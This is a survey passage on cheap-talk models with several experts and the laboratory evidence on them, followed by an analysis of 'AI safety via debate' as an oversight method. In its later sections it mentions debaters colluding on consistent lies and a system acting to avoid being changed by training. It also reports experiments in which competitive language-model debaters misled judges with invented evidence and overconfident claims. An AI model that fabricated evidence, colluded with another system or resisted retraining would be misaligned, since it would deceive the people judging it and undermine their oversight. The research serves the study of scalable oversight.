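Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied experts with unknown biases, but had them compete to be hired. Each expert may be strongly or weakly biased, and declares which before learning the state. The decision maker then hires one of them and hears only his advice. With a single candidate, no pure-strategy equilibrium has both an honest declaration of bias and informative advice. With two, an equilibrium with honest declarations can exist because each expert risks losing the job to the other. The decision maker sometimes does better in this equilibrium than she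 could without the declarations, so a second expert can be useful even if he never gives advice about the state.

### Simultaneous advice in the laboratory

Vespa and Wilson tested Battaglini's construction with 249 subjects at New York University. In each round, two experts saw a randomly chosen point on each of two circles. They simultaneously recommended a position on each circle to a decision maker, who then chose a position on each. Because a circle has no ends, no pair of recommendations could imply an impossible state. Subjects spent five rounds in each role and then five more as decision makers, responding to recommendations that others had made earlier.

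When each expert was biased on only one circle, by 60 degrees, the decision makers averaged 77 in the last five rounds, on a scale where 0 is babbling and 100 is full revelation. In 58 of 240 choices they picked exactly the right combination out of 129,600. Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that both experts were biased on both circles, which changes the strategic problem very little. The average fell to 56 after a partial rotation and to 39 after a full one, and only one of 665 choices was exactly right.

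Noise in the experts' recommendations explains at most half of this decline. Most of the rest arose because the decision makers treated the two circles as separate problems. In the fully rotated case, a decision maker should adjust her choice on one circle by half the gap between the recommendations on the other, but the estimated adjustments were close to zero. When both experts were biased the same way on a circle, decision makers commonly took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. This resembles the rule of believing the lower report, except that they also corrected for exaggeration, which the rule is meant to prevent. The correction was sensible because the experts, on average, recommended points close to their own ideal points.

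Vespa and Wilson also describe a related experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in which some pairs of messages could imply an impossible state. Subjects revealed significantly less when this could happen, as one would expect from Ambrus and Takahashi's argument.

A second expert helped much less on a single issue. Battaglini and colleagues recruited 320 students in Hong Kong for their main experiment on legislative rules. In its open-rule treatments, a decision maker who could choose any action was advised by either one expert or two experts reporting simultaneously, with equal and opposite biases. Battaglini and colleagues compared the data with the fully revealing equilibrium from Krishna and Morgan's article on legislative rules. The table converts the losses to the 0-to-1 scale and adds the best equilibrium with one expert.

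| Expected loss | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One expert, best equilibrium | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| One expert, laboratory | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Two experts, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | 0.0053 | 0.043 |
| Two experts, fully revealing equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Two experts, laboratory | 0.0094 | 0.031 |

The subjects fell well short of full revelation. When the state rose by one point, the action rose by 0.85 points with the smaller bias and 0.60 with the larger, whereas under full revelation it would rise by one point. The second expert reduced the average loss by 30 per cent with the smaller bias and 20 per cent with the larger, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Each average comes from only four independent groups of subjects, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

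A second expert also had less to add than in theory, because single experts revealed much more than in the best equilibrium, as they had in many earlier experiments. Battaglini and colleagues also identified what they call a confusion effect, in which some decision makers who received two conflicting reports ignored both and chose the middle of the range, as they would have done with no advice. With the larger bias, 10.7 per cent of actions fell within half a point of 50 on the 100-point scale, although only 0.5 per cent of states did. Subjects constantly had to deal with conflicting reports, which never occur in the theory's fully revealing equilibria.

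Battaglini and colleagues report a similar habit in an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), who also kept the experts' biases private. The decision makers in that experiment tended to average the exaggerated messages. Averaging cancels equal and opposite exaggerations, but it also gives each expert a reason to exaggerate more.

### Experts who speak in turn

All these experiments used simultaneous messages, so they bear on the 2001 model only indirectly. Gurdal, Ozdogan and Saglam (2013), in *Cheap talk with simultaneous versus sequential messages*, came closer to testing it. They started from one-expert games in which babbling is essentially the only equilibrium, yet subjects tell the truth and trust each other more than that equilibrium predicts. They then added a second expert, who spoke either at the same time as the first or after him. In a further version, the decision maker chose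 between the two procedures.

In *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication*, a later paper on the same three procedures, Bayindir, Gurdal and colleagues found that the excess of honest communication became insignificant with two experts under all three procedures. The two experts shared an interest opposed to the decision maker's. The finding fits Krishna and Morgan's claim that a second like-minded expert is no help. It does not test their more surprising claim that a second expert can make advice less informative, because even one expert should reveal nothing in this game.

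None of these experiments had experts with opposing biases speak in turn or gave one of them a rebuttal, although the theory makes precise predictions for both. With Battaglini and colleagues' biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the semi-revealing equilibrium has losses of about 0.0007 and 0.0053 respectively, far lower than any their subjects achieved with simultaneous advice. Both pairs of biases satisfy the condition in Proposition 5, so a rebuttal should reduce the loss to zero.

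## The model as an analogue of AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people checking their work. In this zero-sum game, both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, systems trained against copies of themselves should end up honest, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

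### How the parts correspond

Most parts of this set-up have a counterpart in Krishna and Morgan's model.

| Krishna and Morgan's model | AI safety via debate |
|---|---|
| Decision maker | Judge |
| Experts | Debaters |
| State | Correct answer |
| Action | Verdict |
| One expert | Consultancy: one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it |
| Opposing biases | Debaters who each gain from the other's defeat |
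| Like biases | Two systems with the same slant |
| Rebuttal | Later turns in the debate |

Suppose a company trains two systems to favor its own products. They correspond to experts biased in the same direction, so in the 2001 model a buyer who heard them in turn would learn no more than from the less biased one alone. Irving and colleagues' debaters may be copies of a single system, but the reward for winning is meant to set them against each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but nobody can define honesty in advance for the training process, so the two could collude on consistent lies.

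Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while studying amplification, not by building on this model. Amplification is a related method in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Irving and colleagues cite neither Krishna and Morgan nor Crawford and Sobel. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which tested debate on people, and *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), which studied it mathematically, don't cite them either.

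Other authors have connected debate to cheap talk. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks how AI systems with aims of their own would choose what to reveal in a debate, and when debate would fail as a result. It lists Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk among the useful tools but does not mention Krishna and Morgan. Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) cites Krishna and Morgan (2001) as an earlier study of cheap talk with several senders. Its own model applies to a person choosing between two chatbots.

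### Debaters who only want to win

The analogy is weakest on the advisers' preferences. Krishna and Morgan's useful experts are moderates, whose preferred action rises with the state. A debater with an assigned side wants the same verdict whatever the truth is, so it resembles an extremist. Two opposed extremists convey no information in any monotonic equilibrium of the 2001 model. The test for self-serving advice doesn't help either, because a debater would benefit from every objection it could make.

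A simpler and more general argument applies to debaters who care only about the verdict. Suppose the runner must decide whether to race on Sunday. The physiotherapist earns a bonus if she stays at home, the coach earns one if she races, and neither cares about her knee. Let v be the highest chance of winning that the physiotherapist can guarantee himself. Since one man wins exactly when the other loses, the coach can argue in a way that keeps the physiotherapist's chance from exceeding v. Both men can say the same things whether she has a torn ligament or a bruise, and winning is worth the same to them in either case, so v does not depend on her injury. She therefore stays at home with probability v whether or not she should race, which makes her decision no better than a guess.

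This holds for any number of rebuttals and however the judge interprets what the men say, even if she announces a rule beforehand, so she can't solve the problem just by committing to a rule.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, made a related argument about language models. They assumed a yes-or-no question, two debaters on opposite sides who care only about the verdict, costless messages, and a judge who draws the best possible inferences. In the equilibrium worst for the judge, the debaters babble and her error rate is the same as without a debate. Chen and colleagues describe this as a worst case, compatible with experiments in which debate helped. But if their assumptions hold strictly, the argument about the runner implies that debate doesn't help the judge in any equilibrium, so the debates that helped must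 have broken at least one of the assumptions.

Irving and colleagues' own version of debate differs in that the debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. With pure cheap talk, however, neither gains by telling the truth. If their answers conflict and the judge can't tell which is false, she can only pick at random, and a liar wins as often as an honest debater. Both honesty and babbling are then equilibria.

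Trainers could instead try to make the debaters moderates, but a moderate's reward would have to depend on the correct answer, which the trainers are holding the debate to find. Another difference, which AISI points out, is that an adviser's aims are fixed in most economic models, whereas training can change an AI system's aims in response to its behaviour. A system aware of this might act to avoid being changed. The judge could not then simply take the system's bias as known, as the decision maker does in the 2001 model.

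### A judge with some knowledge of her own

The argument about the runner also assumes that she knows nothing that could expose a false statement. Hörner and Onuchic drop this assumption. In their basic model, one speaker knows the state exactly and the other, a quack, knows nothing about it. Both want only to be chosen, and they speak simultaneously. The judge doesn't know which speaker is the quack, but she has a rough private estimate of the state and knows how far off it can be.

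In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth. The quack picks his message at random from the same distribution as the true state, and the judge rejects any message too far from her own estimate. If that estimate is never off by more than a twentieth of the range of states, the quack's message passes this check about one time in ten. When it passes, she has an even chance of choosing correctly, so overall she identifies the expert about 95 per cent of the time.

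When both messages are plausible, the judge chooses the more extreme one. A quack would otherwise prefer to say something moderate, because moderate claims are more likely to look plausible. The rule removes this advantage and also keeps the expert from shifting his report towards the middle.

Speakers who don't care about the state can thus be informative if the judge's own knowledge makes a false statement riskier than a true one. Hörner and Onuchic also prove that a more elaborate debate would not improve the judge's chance of finding the expert. That result depends on one speaker being less informed than the other, whereas both of Krishna and Morgan's experts are fully informed.

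### Evidence and checkable steps

The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues relies on verifiable evidence, which the 2001 model excludes. The debaters can show the judge small pieces of a document or image that is too large for her to examine. Irving and colleagues wrote that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

"AI safety via debate" illustrated this with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two systems took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. The judge chose the true digit for 88.9 per cent of the pictures. The figure fell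 to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest system did not have to name a false digit in advance and could win with any wrong answer.

Debaters can also narrow a claim that is too large for the judge to check down to one that the judge can check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that figure in the same way, and after about 30 steps they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the figures add up at each step and test whether that number is prime. Alice therefore does best to give the right total at the start.

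In the debate about primes, each further turn brings the lie closer to a claim the judge can check, whereas rebuttal in the 2001 model deters lies without letting the decision maker check anything.

Dividing an argument into steps doesn't always reveal its flaw. Michael and colleagues describe an earlier study by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which people debated difficult physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. If such arguments are easy to make and hard to distinguish from sound ones, it may be harder to refute a false claim than to argue for it.

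Heckett and Conitzer make the claim about lies precise. In their framework, the facts limit which arguments each side can make, both sides want only to win, and the judge commits in advance to a rule for choosing the winner. Their example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly helped or harmed productivity. One economist has 32 historical cases on his side and his opponent has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so she can't tell from these cases alone who is right.

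She can learn more by publishing a random ranking of every set of four cases that either economist might submit. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and his opponent only 70, so the wrong side wins with probability

70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.002,

or about one time in 500. If each economist also knows which cases the other has, a more complicated rule reduces this to less than one in 28,000.

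The ranking works because the facts support many more arguments on one side than on the other. If both sides had equally many, the ranking would be no better than a coin toss. Whether debate favors the truth therefore depends on how many more arguments an honest debater can make that will survive checking.

### Advisers who commit in advance

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, studied AI advisers who, like Krishna and Morgan's experts, care about what the user does rather than about winning. Unlike those experts, each adviser commits to a way of conversing before learning the facts. This represents a company fixing a model's behavior before releasing it. The user knows how every adviser will respond and can question them all.

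Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the advisers' aims matches the user's. Suppose several drug companies offer medical AI systems to a doctor. Each system aims to help the patient recover but is also biased toward its own company's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's.

They then show that the user does as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could lead her to the best action. If she did worse, any one of the advisers could switch to giving her all the information she needs, and the result would be the same whichever of them switched. The switch would raise her payoff and, with it, the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs. At least one adviser would therefore gain by switching, which cannot be true in an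 equilibrium. If the weighted average matches her payoff only to within ε, she loses at most 2ε.

Krishna and Morgan's quadratic experts fit this condition exactly if their biases are opposed. An expert's payoff can be written as

−(y − t − b)² = −(y − t)² + 2b(y − t) − b².

The first term is the decision maker's own payoff and the last is a constant. The middle term disappears from the average if the weighted biases sum to zero. With biases of −1/4 and 1/8, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the sum zero. If both biases have the same sign, no weights work, because a weighted average of two numbers with the same sign can't be zero. The size of the biases doesn't matter, so even two experts with extreme, opposite biases would tell the user everything.

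In the quadratic case, however, commitment would be enough without competition. Before learning the state, an expert ranks ways of informing the decision maker just as she does, so even a lone expert would commit to full honesty if he could. Competition matters more in the medical example, where a single company could gain by steering doctors towards its drug.

Collina and colleagues tested their condition on film ratings, ethical judgments and opinion polls. For the ethical judgments, they gave a language model one prompt to represent a person and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfect AI advisers, then compared the answers on 1,000 scenarios. In all three areas, the best weighted average of the AI responses was substantially closer to the target than any single set of responses. These tests support the assumption about the advisers' aims, but they do not show that deployed systems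 commit to policies that users understand, which the theorem also requires.

### Experiments with debaters

Michael and colleagues ran an early test of debate against consultancy in 2023. Judges chose between one right and one wrong answer to each question about a short story they had not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one of the answers. In a consultancy, one person defended a single answer, which was the right one in half the cases. The speakers could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

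The judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the debates were also shorter. These results bear most clearly on the model's assumption that nobody can check what an expert says. If the judges had had only the consultant's word to go on, a consultant with a randomly assigned side should have left them at 50 per cent. A single consultant with access to genuine quotations took them almost halfway from chance to certainty, and an opponent added another ten points. The judges' mistakes suggest why the opponent helped. In about half of the consultancies that misled them, they had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

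When GPT-4 replaced the speakers, accuracy was 78 per cent with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. Judges did better when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right one (74 per cent). Unlike Krishna and Morgan's experts, GPT-4 evidently could not lie as easily as it could tell the truth. These results are now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and a more skilful liar would make consultancy less reliable.

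Chen and colleagues' experiments bear on another assumption, that the decision maker interprets advice rationally. They asked language models to find errors in answers written by GPT-4, and scored the models out of 100 on a measure that mainly rewards catching every error. The table gives averages over ten runs for two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In each debate, the same model served as the judge and the first debater.

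| Method | GPT-4o-mini judges | Llama judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's model alone | 81.0 | 77.3 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 | 71.0 |
| Debate aimed at agreement | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 83.1 |

Babbling cannot explain these losses. A rational judge who heard nothing useful would ignore the debate and do as well as before, but GPT-4o-mini lost 19 points. Chen and colleagues found that the competitive debaters misled the judge by inventing evidence and making overconfident claims.

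In the collaborative version, Chen and colleagues told the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, this amounts to asking the experts to give up their biases. The instruction worked on models whose only bias came from a prompt assigning them a side. A system that had acquired its bias in training might not comply, and the debate proposal is meant for such systems.
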